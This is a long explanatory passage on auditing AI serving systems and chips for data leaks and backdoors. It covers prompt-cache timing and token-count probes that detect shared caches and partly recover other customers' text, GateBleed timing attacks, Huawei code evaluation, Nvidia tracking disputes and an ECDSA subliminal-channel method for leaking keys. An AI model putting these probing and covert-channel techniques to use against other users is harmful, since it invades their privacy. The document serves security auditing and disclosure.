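The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph correctly. The checker's rule for matrix multiplication describes what the operation should do, not what a particular compute kernel does. On an Nvidia GPU, the kernel may come from the closed cuBLAS library or pass through the closed PTX translator. If the resulting kernel copied data between rows of a matrix, by accident or on purpose, the model would still pass the check. It would also pass if the GPU's firmware or a commercial AI company's private serving software leaked data between users.

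The study explicitly excludes timing. A model can keep the users' numbers completely separate while one user's long request delays another's answer.

An auditor with their own GPU can test some of these closed parts together. Gond and colleagues found that most kernels used in language models add numbers in the same order for all inputs of the same size. With such kernels, the auditor can keep one request and the batch size fixed, change only the content of the other requests, and compare the fixed request's outputs bit by bit. Any difference would be strong evidence of a leak. Changing the number or length of the other requests could also alter the output through harmless rounding differences. The test would miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. Customers of a commercial service normally can't run it, because they don't control who else is in the batch.

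### How much the leaks could carry

None of the studies of unintended leaks measured a capacity in bits per second. Küchler and colleagues showed that the quantization leak exists in 269 files but did not try to send data through it. Yona and colleagues measured their attack in queries instead of seconds. One of 27 equally likely characters carries 4.75 bits, so at about 100 queries per character, the attack extracted roughly 0.05 bits per query.

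The experiments by Foerster and colleagues allow a rough upper estimate of how fast one user could read another's answer. Their models choose from about 50,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 15.6 bits. At 85 tokens a second, the speed of each request on Gond and colleagues' server, about 1,300 bits would leak each second, enough to reveal a 256-bit key in 0.2 seconds. Ordinary text would carry far less information, because many of its words are predictable. A deliberate sender could transmit more by asking the model to repeat a coded message. But the estimate assumes a batch of two and no noise, and nobody has shown how much of the signal would remain readable on a busy GPU. The backdoor built by Küchler and colleagues wouldn't have this problem, because it copies the victim's answer directly, as fast as the model produces it.

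## Timing tests for shared caches in commercial language-model services

A customer of a commercial AI service can time its answers but can't inspect the server or choose whose requests are processed in the same batch. Researchers have used these timings to find out whether services store one customer's text in a form that another customer can detect.

### How a prompt cache reveals text

Before a language model starts its answer, it processes the prompt and calculates intermediate results for each token. In most language models, these results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same text produce the same results for the opening. A service can save time by storing and reusing these results, a technique called prompt caching. It suits applications that send the same long instructions with every request, and OpenAI discounts reused tokens by up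 to 95%.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the serving software finds stored results. It divides the prompt into blocks of tokens and calculates a hash for each:

h₀ = H(block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j).

Each block's hash depends on all the text up to the end of that block, so a match at block j means the two prompts are identical through block j. The formula includes nothing that identifies the customer, so one customer's request can reuse results from another's unless the operator adds an identifier.

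When two customers of a service with a shared cache submit the same text, the second customer's answer begins sooner, though it doesn't include the first customer's text. If someone submits a copy of a confidential contract, an unusually fast answer suggests that another customer has recently submitted the same contract. Two customers could also use the cache as a covert channel, with the sender submitting an agreed prompt for a 1 and nothing for a 0.

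### The Stanford audit

In September and October 2024, a team at Stanford University tested 17 services through their public interfaces. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, describe a test with five steps:

1. To produce a cache miss, send a long prompt of random letters. Nobody else is likely to have sent it, so the service can't have stored it.
2. To produce a hit, send a different random prompt from a "victim" account, then send one with the same opening from an "attacker" account.
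3. Time the responses, and collect 250 expected hits and 250 expected misses.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the expected hits are faster.
5. Start with one account in both roles, to see whether the service has a detectable cache at all. Then use separate accounts to see who shares it.

The team used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Unlike the t-test for compiled code, it doesn't rely on averages. Let F(t) be the fraction of responses that arrive within t seconds. The test finds the largest lead that the hits have over the misses at any time t:

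D = max [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)].

If the two groups really have the same distribution, the probability of a lead at least this large is approximately

p = exp(−2D²nm / (n + m)),

where n and m are the numbers of hits and misses. With 250 of each, p is exp(−250D²).

The researchers reported a cache only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸. When they ran several related tests, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Testing each of 17 services without caches once at the conventional 5% threshold would give a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. At 10⁻⁸, the chance is less than one in five million.

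They detected caches at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache between customers.

The researchers also concluded from response times that a closed OpenAI model, which converts text into lists of numbers for search, was "decoder-only", meaning that its results for each token don't depend on later text. The model responded faster to prompts that shared only their opening with an earlier prompt. If its results did depend on later text, as they do in some other models used for this purpose, a different ending would have made the stored results useless.

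After the team disclosed its findings, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

### What the test can and can't separate

Suppose an auditor collects only five times of each kind:

| | Response times in seconds |
|---|---|
| Expected hits | 0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28, 0.52 |
| Expected misses | 0.29, 0.41, 0.43, 0.46, 0.50 |

Four of the five hits and none of the misses arrived within 0.28 seconds, so D is 0.8. The approximation is poor for such small groups, but counting all the possible orders of five hits and five misses gives an exact p of 10/252, or about 4%. Even if every hit were faster than every miss, p would be 1/252, so five samples of each kind cannot meet the Stanford threshold.

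With 250 samples of each kind, D has to be at least about 0.27 for the auditor to detect a cache. D might be only 0.1 if the cache saves little time or the network adds a lot of noise. Then p is exp(−2.5), or 8%, which is too high to rule out chance. Detecting a cache at that D would take about 1,840 samples of each kind.

Detecting a cache is also easier than learning whether it contains one particular text. If D is 0.27 and hits and misses are equally likely, the best single time threshold classifies only about 64% of responses correctly. Repeating the measurement may not help, because the first attempt may put the guessed text into the cache and make every later attempt fast.

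### Sharing returns through intermediaries

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, repeated the test in November and December 2025 with 250 pairs of samples per configuration. It covered OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, both directly and through OpenRouter. Some services also report how many tokens they took from the cache, so Fahey recorded these counts too. The results for two separate accounts were:

| Route | OpenAI | Groq | Fireworks |
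|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |
| OpenRouter, using its own accounts with the providers | Counts showed reuse in 4.8% of requests | Counts showed reuse in all requests | Timing showed sharing (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) |
| OpenRouter, using each customer's own provider account | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |

The providers separated their own customers, but they treated all of OpenRouter's users as a single customer. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which asked to see the code but did not respond after receiving access.

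The counts were often more reliable than the times. For OpenAI, the counts showed a cache in four of six configurations, while the timing test detected none. In a direct test of Groq with a single account, hits averaged 0.77 seconds and misses 0.46. Fahey's two-sided test flagged this difference, but a one-sided test for faster hits would not have. The timing test between two direct Groq accounts gave a p-value of 0.008, which would have been positive at the 5% threshold, although the counts showed no sharing.

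*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used cached-token counts for a shorter test with four requests. Alice sends a new prompt, Bob sends the same prompt, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If the service reports 1,408 cached tokens for both Bob's first request and Alice's repeat, and 0 for the other two, Bob has reused Alice's results. If it reports 1,408 for Alice's repeat and 0 for the other three, the cache worked for Alice but not for Bob. Without Alice's second request, an auditor couldn't distinguish isolation from a cache that had failed to store the prompt.

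The researchers tried to run this test on 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter. Twelve showed cache sharing between accounts, one did not, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. The researchers also tested five open-source programs that companies use to forward requests. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and when two customers used the same provider account, all five programs exposed one customer's cache to the other.

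They then tried to recover text, and on one commercial route they identified eight unknown words in a row, each from a list of four candidates. This took 258 requests, about half of them for a control run without the victim's text, and revealed 16 bits, or about one-sixteenth of a bit per request. With 2,048 candidates for each word, they estimate the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. As with the quantization leak, confirming a known text is much easier than recovering an unknown one.

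### What the providers document

OpenAI now says that it doesn't share caches between organisations. It also warns about "cache-hit probing" between users of the same application, and recommends that developers give each user a separate cache key. Anthropic already promised isolation between organisations in 2024, in *Prompt Caching (beta)*. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic now also separates workspaces within an organisation, but allows only 100 workspaces. A forwarding service with more customers than that has to put some of them in the same workspace.

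Descriptions of who shares a cache don't always agree. For Claude models on Google's cloud, Sun and colleagues say that customers share a cache across an organisation, while Google Cloud's *prompt caching* describes it as limited to a single project. One description may be out of date, and customers could use the four-request test to check which boundary applies.

*Mirage* (2026) notes that giving each user a private cache removes the timing signal between users but also the savings from shared prompt openings. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, private caches raised the cost of processing prompts to between 2.29 and 3.14 times that of a fully shared cache. Sharing only an application's public instructions raised it by 1.7% to 2.5%.

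### GateBleed

Earlier work can also make a processor respond faster, even when the processor has stored no text. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit for AI calculations in each core of recent Xeon server processors. When the unit is idle, it powers down in stages that Intel had not documented. A matrix multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer idle periods.

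The researchers changed the clock speed, sleep settings, operating system and the numbers in the calculation, but the stages remained. The processor's power consumption also fell in steps as the breaks grew longer. Intel confirmed the findings.

A program can time one of its own multiplications to learn whether another program on the same core has recently used the multiplication unit. This can reveal decisions inside an AI model. Some models stop early when they are confident of an answer, and models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early stop is a clue that the input was in the training data.

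| What the attacker inferred | Test model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model stopped early | Six-layer image classifier | 99.72% |
| Whether a text was in the training data | 24-layer language model that could stop after layer 12 | 81% |
| Which of two experts the model used | Experts differing by at least eight layers | 100% |
| Which of two experts the model used | Experts differing by three layers | 69% |
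| Which of two experts the model used | Experts differing by two layers | 46% |

These conditions favoured the attacker, who could run a program on the victim's core and submit inputs to the model. The language models were small, with only 784 sentences of training data. Many commercial mixture-of-experts models have experts of equal size, which this method probably couldn't tell apart.

The 81% figure can also be misleading. The attack recognised 78% of training texts but wrongly flagged 16% of the others. If an attacker tested 10,000 texts and 100 of them were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 1,584.

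Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024. According to the *GateBleed* slides by Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, it removes the two longest delays, but the attacks on AI models still work with the remaining ones. Keeping the unit fully on would remove the signal but use up to 12% more power.

Customers of a remote service would find the effect much harder to detect. The longest delay for a single multiplication is about 10 microseconds, while the average response times in Fahey's tests ranged from about 0.3 to 1.8 seconds. Kalyanapu and colleagues, however, sent a signal across one network link, using a program with a Spectre-type flaw that triggered the unit. The signal carried one bit every 15 seconds, so sending a 256-bit key would take 64 minutes. The Lenovo update blocks this remote version.

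### Limits of testing from outside

Network noise can hide a real cache from a timing test. The test in the Stanford audit didn't detect DeepSeek's cache, which existed at the time. Routing can also hide a cache. OpenAI stores results on individual machines, so a request that reaches a different machine misses the cache. Token counts aren't affected by network noise, but they mainly show what the customer is billed for, and OpenAI warns that a request billed at the cached rate isn't necessarily faster.

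Providers can also change their systems without telling the auditor, and a test that worked on one model may fail on the next. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI reuses results only up to certain points, usually the end of a message. Fahey's probes matched only the first 95% of a prompt, so if the prompt were a single message, such probes would normally produce no match on these models, even within one account. An auditor who missed this change could mistake the lack of a match for isolation between customers.

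Terms of service make it harder to obtain the necessary accounts. Testing OpenAI's isolation requires two organisations, but Sun and colleagues report that customers have to ask OpenAI to create an additional one. The company's terms also prohibit sharing accounts or transferring access keys, so an auditor can't borrow someone else's. Researchers have good reason to probe only their own prompts, since guessing at other customers' text would invade those customers' privacy. As a result, the audits show that text could leak, but not how often other customers' text has leaked.

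A service can pass every cache test and still leak information through packet sizes. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a study of services that sent each token in a separate encrypted packet. The packet sizes revealed the length of each token, and these lengths were enough to reconstruct 29% of the responses.

Detecting a shared cache doesn't show who shares it. A hit from a second account could mean that the provider shares one cache between all its customers, or that an intermediary sends both accounts' requests through one provider account. Sun and colleagues distinguished these cases on one OpenRouter route by giving each account its own provider credentials. Sharing fell from five out of five trials to none, so it had come from the intermediary's common account. A hit on a stranger's text shows only that somebody who shares the cache sent it. That person is nearly anonymous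 among thousands of customers, but if only two share the cache, each can probably identify the other.

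## Government suspicion of Huawei equipment and Nvidia chips

A government can demand access that ordinary customers can't get. Britain had security-cleared staff read the source code of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. They found hundreds of flaws, but for years they could not show that the code they had read was what ran in British networks. China's internet regulator has accused Nvidia of building tracking and shutdown functions into a chip. Nvidia denies this, and the accusation is much harder to check.

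### The evaluation centre in Banbury

The telecoms company BT chose Huawei as a supplier in the mid-2000s, and officials did not tell ministers. The UK Government accepted in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) that officials should have told ministers. As Huawei won contracts with other British operators, it agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. The centre's staff look for vulnerabilities in Huawei's products and report them to the operators, Huawei and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

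Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that such "self-policing" was unlikely to provide enough assurance, and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff instead. The National Security Adviser rejected this proposal in a review published as the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers whose technology was in its products, which would have complicated access for anyone who didn't work for Huawei.

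The review recommended stronger supervision instead. From 2014, an Oversight Board monitored the centre, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. GCHQ also led the selection of the centre's senior managers. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All of them needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it, which typically took six months. One recruit did not get clearance and had to leave.

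The government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. They found no major problems in 2018, but the board had told them not to judge the quality of the technical work or whether the overall arrangement was appropriate. The NCSC assessed the technical work and rated it highly.

### What the staff found

The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and programs that let an incoming message overwrite memory.

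Such mistakes accumulated in the software for a 4G base station. One version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, the encryption library, from four different releases. A later version had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safe memory-copying functions, which check that the data will fit in its destination. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to such functions used unsafe versions. Some source code also redefined a safe function so that the compiler replaced it with an unsafe one. The programmer would write something like

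```
safe_copy(destination, limit, source, size)
```

and the compiler would discard the limit. An auditor who searched the source code for unsafe functions could easily miss this, because the name on the page was that of the safe one.

The following year, the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line broadband, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to limit the risk. Huawei fixed the flaws, but its update added a command that could turn off some of the product's other protections. The centre normally told Huawei, the NCSC and the operators about a flaw at the same time, but in 2019 it found another so serious that Britain delayed giving Huawei the full details until the operators could respond.

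### Why binary equivalence took so long

Reading source code is useful only if the equipment runs a program built from that code. To check this, the centre had to compile Huawei's source code in Banbury and compare the result with the program that Huawei supplied to operators. The two files could differ in harmless details such as a date, but somebody had to be able to explain every difference.

| Year | Progress |
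|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt failed because Huawei had sent only part of the source code |
| 2017 | Huawei sent the code again, and every new package contained more than before |
| Early 2018 | Huawei could repeatably build one of four pilot products |
| End of 2018 | No British operator had been able to install that version, and checks on the other three products were unfinished |
| 2019 | The centre verified eight product builds |
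| 2020 | Huawei again met the requirement for eight builds and promised to do so for all network products sold to British operators from December |

Besides the incomplete source code, the centre found that Huawei didn't start each build on a clean machine, so old source files could get mixed in. Some compilers produced different output from the same input, or changed their optimisations depending on the machine's settings. Components with the same version number sometimes contained different code. Wheeler's test for compiler backdoors would also fail under these conditions.

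These faults affected Huawei as well as its auditors. The NCSC had limited confidence that the company knew what was in any particular build, so a programmer who fixed a flaw in one version could not be sure it was gone from the others. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020), four British operators were using five different versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. The eight verified builds came from a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain that effort without changing how it built all its software.

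Even perfect equivalence would only have shown that the centre was reading the right code, not that the code was safe.

### What "limited assurance" meant

The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that it could offer only limited assurance, because nobody could trace the software in British networks back to the source code the centre had examined. A year later it also cited the poor quality of Huawei's engineering. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board said the company had not yet specified how it would use the money.

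The board was judging whether Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment in the long term. It did not conclude that British networks had become less secure, and it pointed out that operators could protect themselves better once they knew about the flaws. The NCSC thought it knew the existing equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency. It lacked that confidence about new products, because Huawei's teams worked so differently that findings about one product might not apply to another.

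The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei effectively fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020. But the centre found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

### Hundreds of flaws but no evidence of sabotage

The NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than interference by the Chinese state, caused the defects. The evidence fits this explanation. The mistakes occurred across many products, and some came from old OpenSSL code with publicly known flaws. A spy agency that wanted secret access would have little reason to rely on a weakness that criminals and rival agencies could also use.

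But this judgment covers only the flaws that the centre found. GCHQ had said from the beginning that nobody could check more than a million lines of code and be certain of finding everything. A skilled saboteur can also make a deliberate flaw look like a mistake. To tell the two apart, an investigator would want to know who wrote the code, when and why. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace each program back to its source code and programmers, but the company's records were often too poor for this.

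Even the redefined copying function has an innocent explanation. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. That suggests they were trying to satisfy Huawei's coding rules with as little work as possible, not that they were helping a government.

### Sanctions that blocked the evaluators

US sanctions eventually did more to limit Huawei's role in Britain than anything the centre found. In May 2019 the United States restricted technology sales to Huawei. The restrictions also applied to the centre because Huawei owned it, and they delayed some of its tools and equipment. The United States tightened the rules in May 2020, and the NCSC concluded that they would prevent Huawei from sending affected equipment, designs and compiled programs to the centre. To avoid this, Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that November.

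The sanctions also forced Huawei to redesign its products without US technology. The NCSC expected the new equipment to contain unfamiliar chips, possibly made with untested design tools, and thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in it. The NCSC changed its advice because it doubted that anyone could assess future equipment, not because it had found a backdoor. The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced a legal order for 35 operators to remove Huawei from public 5G networks by the end of 2027.

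Outsiders now know less about the Huawei equipment that remains. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the oversight board's annual reports stopped appearing after 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since closed the board, which it says has been replaced by stronger arrangements within the responsible department.

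### China's accusation against Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export controls. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* explains that the United States had just lifted further restrictions on selling it. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*.

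Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs do not and should not contain kill switches or backdoors. His cautionary example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project to build official access into encryption hardware.

Neither the remarks attributed to American experts nor Nvidia's denial is a test result that an outsider could reproduce. Nvidia's reasons for opposing backdoors explain its policy but can't show what is in the chip.

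The owner of an H20 could test part of the accusation. The chip has no network connection of its own, so it would normally have to send its location through the server that contains it. The owner could record everything that leaves the server and look for messages they can't attribute to the installed software. Finding none would show only that the chip had sent nothing detectable during the test.

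A shutdown function would be harder to find, because it could do nothing until it received a secret command. An auditor would need to read the source code of Nvidia's firmware, confirm that the shipped binary was built from it, and compare the chip's circuits with a trustworthy layout. Attestation wouldn't help, because approved firmware could contain the function.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

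The accusation came two months after US politicians had proposed a law to track exported chips. Smugglers were supplying Chinese buyers with chips that the United States had banned from sale in China, often through companies in Southeast Asia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of this trade in three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. According to PBS News, he told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

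One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that identifies it. The reply can't travel faster than light, so the distance d between chip and server can't be more than

d = v × (t − s) / 2,

where t is the time until the reply arrives, s is the least time the chip needs to sign it, and v is the speed of the signal. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds and signing takes almost no time, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres.

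| Round trip | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

The last column matters because radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light does through fibre. A smuggler with a radio link could send replies faster than the fibre limit allows, so a cautious checker would use the higher speed. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds by any route.

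The method can show that a chip is close to a server, but not that it is far away, because congestion, indirect cables or a deliberate pause can all slow a reply. Delay could therefore make a chip that really is in Malaysia fail the test, but it can't help a chip in China pass. The checker also has to avoid overestimating s, the signing time. If it allows 4 milliseconds and a smuggler finds a way to sign in 1, the chip can be 300 kilometres further away than calculated.

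The key must also stay inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could put a copy in a cheap computer near the landmark and move the GPU anywhere. A successful check shows only where the chip was at that moment, so officials would have to repeat it.

Satellite navigation would give a more exact position, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach most chips inside a data centre. Researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 using ordinary Google cloud servers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

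### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House of Representatives. The bill would require location checks on exported AI chips but leave the choice of method open. Manufacturers would have 180 days to comply after it became law. Critics considered this deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key and that new firmware might be enough. Either version will lapse unless it passes both houses before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

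Nvidia resisted endorsing the act in 2025 but has since introduced its own tracking. On November 30, 2026, it announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, which checks the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

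The visits should help establish why a chip has disappeared from the tool's records, since it could be stolen, broken or disconnected. Neither measure shows who is using a chip, and a customer in China can rent computing time on one that never leaves Malaysia. Nvidia says it is applying separate Commerce Department rules on remote access.

### Whether a disclosed tracker is a backdoor

Supporters of location checks argue that a function everyone knows about is not a backdoor. The timing method gives a chip's maximum distance from a server, not its address. It works without reading the customer's data or being able to turn off the chip.

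In 2025, Nvidia objected mainly to permanent hardware controls, which customers can't remove and attackers might learn to exploit. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, the company prefers software features that users control. Fleet Intelligence is software, but a cloud provider that must run it to buy chips has less control than one that runs it by choice.

Foreign customers may care more about who receives the information than about how the tool works. Industry groups warned Congress that tracking requirements could be costly and ineffective. Other critics fear the requirements could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. A location check also regularly connects the chip to an outside party, and a later firmware update could use that connection for other purposes, such as a shutdown command.

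By the definitions used for covert channels, a disclosed location check is an ordinary communication channel, because its purpose is to send information. But it could contain a covert channel of the kind cryptographers call a subliminal channel. Some signature methods, including the widely used ECDSA, need a new random number for each signature. Malicious firmware could sign the same message with different random numbers until the last eight bits of the signature matched eight bits of a secret. This would take about 256 attempts on average, and the result would still be a valid signature that looked random. With one check a day, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 32 days. Nothing suggests that Nvidia's chips contain such a channel, but the customer couldn't rule it out by inspecting the replies.

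Disclosure therefore settles whether the vendor hid the function's main purpose. The customer still has to trust the firmware that carries it out.

### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

Researchers have recently found strong evidence against one long-standing suspicion of a government backdoor. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that many computers use to exchange keys and sign messages. Each came with a "seed", a number supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain how it had chosen the seeds. According to Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, a standard procedure used a hash function to turn each seed into a curve.

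The hash prevented the NSA from choosing a curve and then calculating a seed for it, but the agency could have tried one seed after another. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) analyses how the author of a standard might do this while satisfying the public's tests. If the NSA had known a secret way to break one curve in a million, it would have needed to try about a million seeds to find a weak curve. Nobody could tell from the published seed how many others the agency had rejected.

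According to a rumour, Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds by hashing English sentences. Solinas died in early 2023, and that year Valsorda announced a reward for finding the original sentences. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, by Schneier, gives the amount as $12,000. A guest on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that nobody serious would worry about the seeds once someone found an intelligible sentence behind them.

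In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had found the source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random-number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock, and the supposed sentences did not exist. Valsorda reproduced the result and announced it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

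This makes a backdoor much less plausible because it greatly limits the number of seeds the NSA could have tried. A 160-bit seed has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, but if the clock counted whole seconds, a year would offer only about 31.5 million starting values. The NSA could still have chosen a second that produced a weak curve, so the finding doesn't rule out manipulation. But the agency would have needed a secret weakness common enough to turn up in a search of that size, and cryptographers haven't found one in more than 25 years of studying the curves.

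The seeds were much easier to investigate than the H20. They had been public since 2000, so anyone with a theory of how they were generated could test it without the NSA's cooperation, by running a generator and checking whether it produced the same numbers. The H20's firmware produces no public result that could be used in the same way to check for a hidden function.

### Legal limits on outside testing

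An auditor with the necessary skills and equipment may still need permission. Nvidia's licence for its CUDA software forbids users to reverse-engineer, decompile or disassemble it. US courts have enforced such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an appeals court upheld a licence's ban on reverse engineering, although copyright law might otherwise have allowed it. European Union law gives auditors more protection. Anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract can't take away that right. Decompiling is legal only in narrower circumstances.

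Licences can also restrict what testers publish. In 2018, the licence for an Intel microcode update addressing a transient-execution flaw prohibited users from publishing benchmarks. Intel withdrew the restriction after public criticism.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) generally forbids people to bypass technical protections on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on firmware, and this can apply even to someone who owns the device. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions. One covers good-faith security research on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or whose owner has given permission, provided the researcher takes care to avoid harming anyone.

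That exemption would probably cover an auditor who decrypted firmware on their own computer to look for leaks. It doesn't cover giving other people tools for breaking the protection, so it is riskier to share what they would need to repeat an experiment. It also doesn't override a licence or computer intrusion laws. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It reasoned that the main obstacles came from the companies' terms of service and their power to close accounts, not from Section 1201.

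Photographing a chip is legally simpler because the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act (1984) explicitly allows people to copy a chip's layout to analyse or evaluate it. Auditing a commercial AI service raises different legal problems because the computers belong to somebody else. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the company can still sue researchers or cancel their accounts.

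Auditors who work with the vendor avoid most of these risks but usually accept other restrictions. In 2020, an unspecified contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which Huawei products the centre would analyse, and the board insisted that no contract should do so. Under the board's rules, information from the centre's work was confidential unless its owner agreed to release it, with an exception for official reports. The public could therefore learn that the centre had found several hundred flaws and issues in 2018, but not what most of them were.
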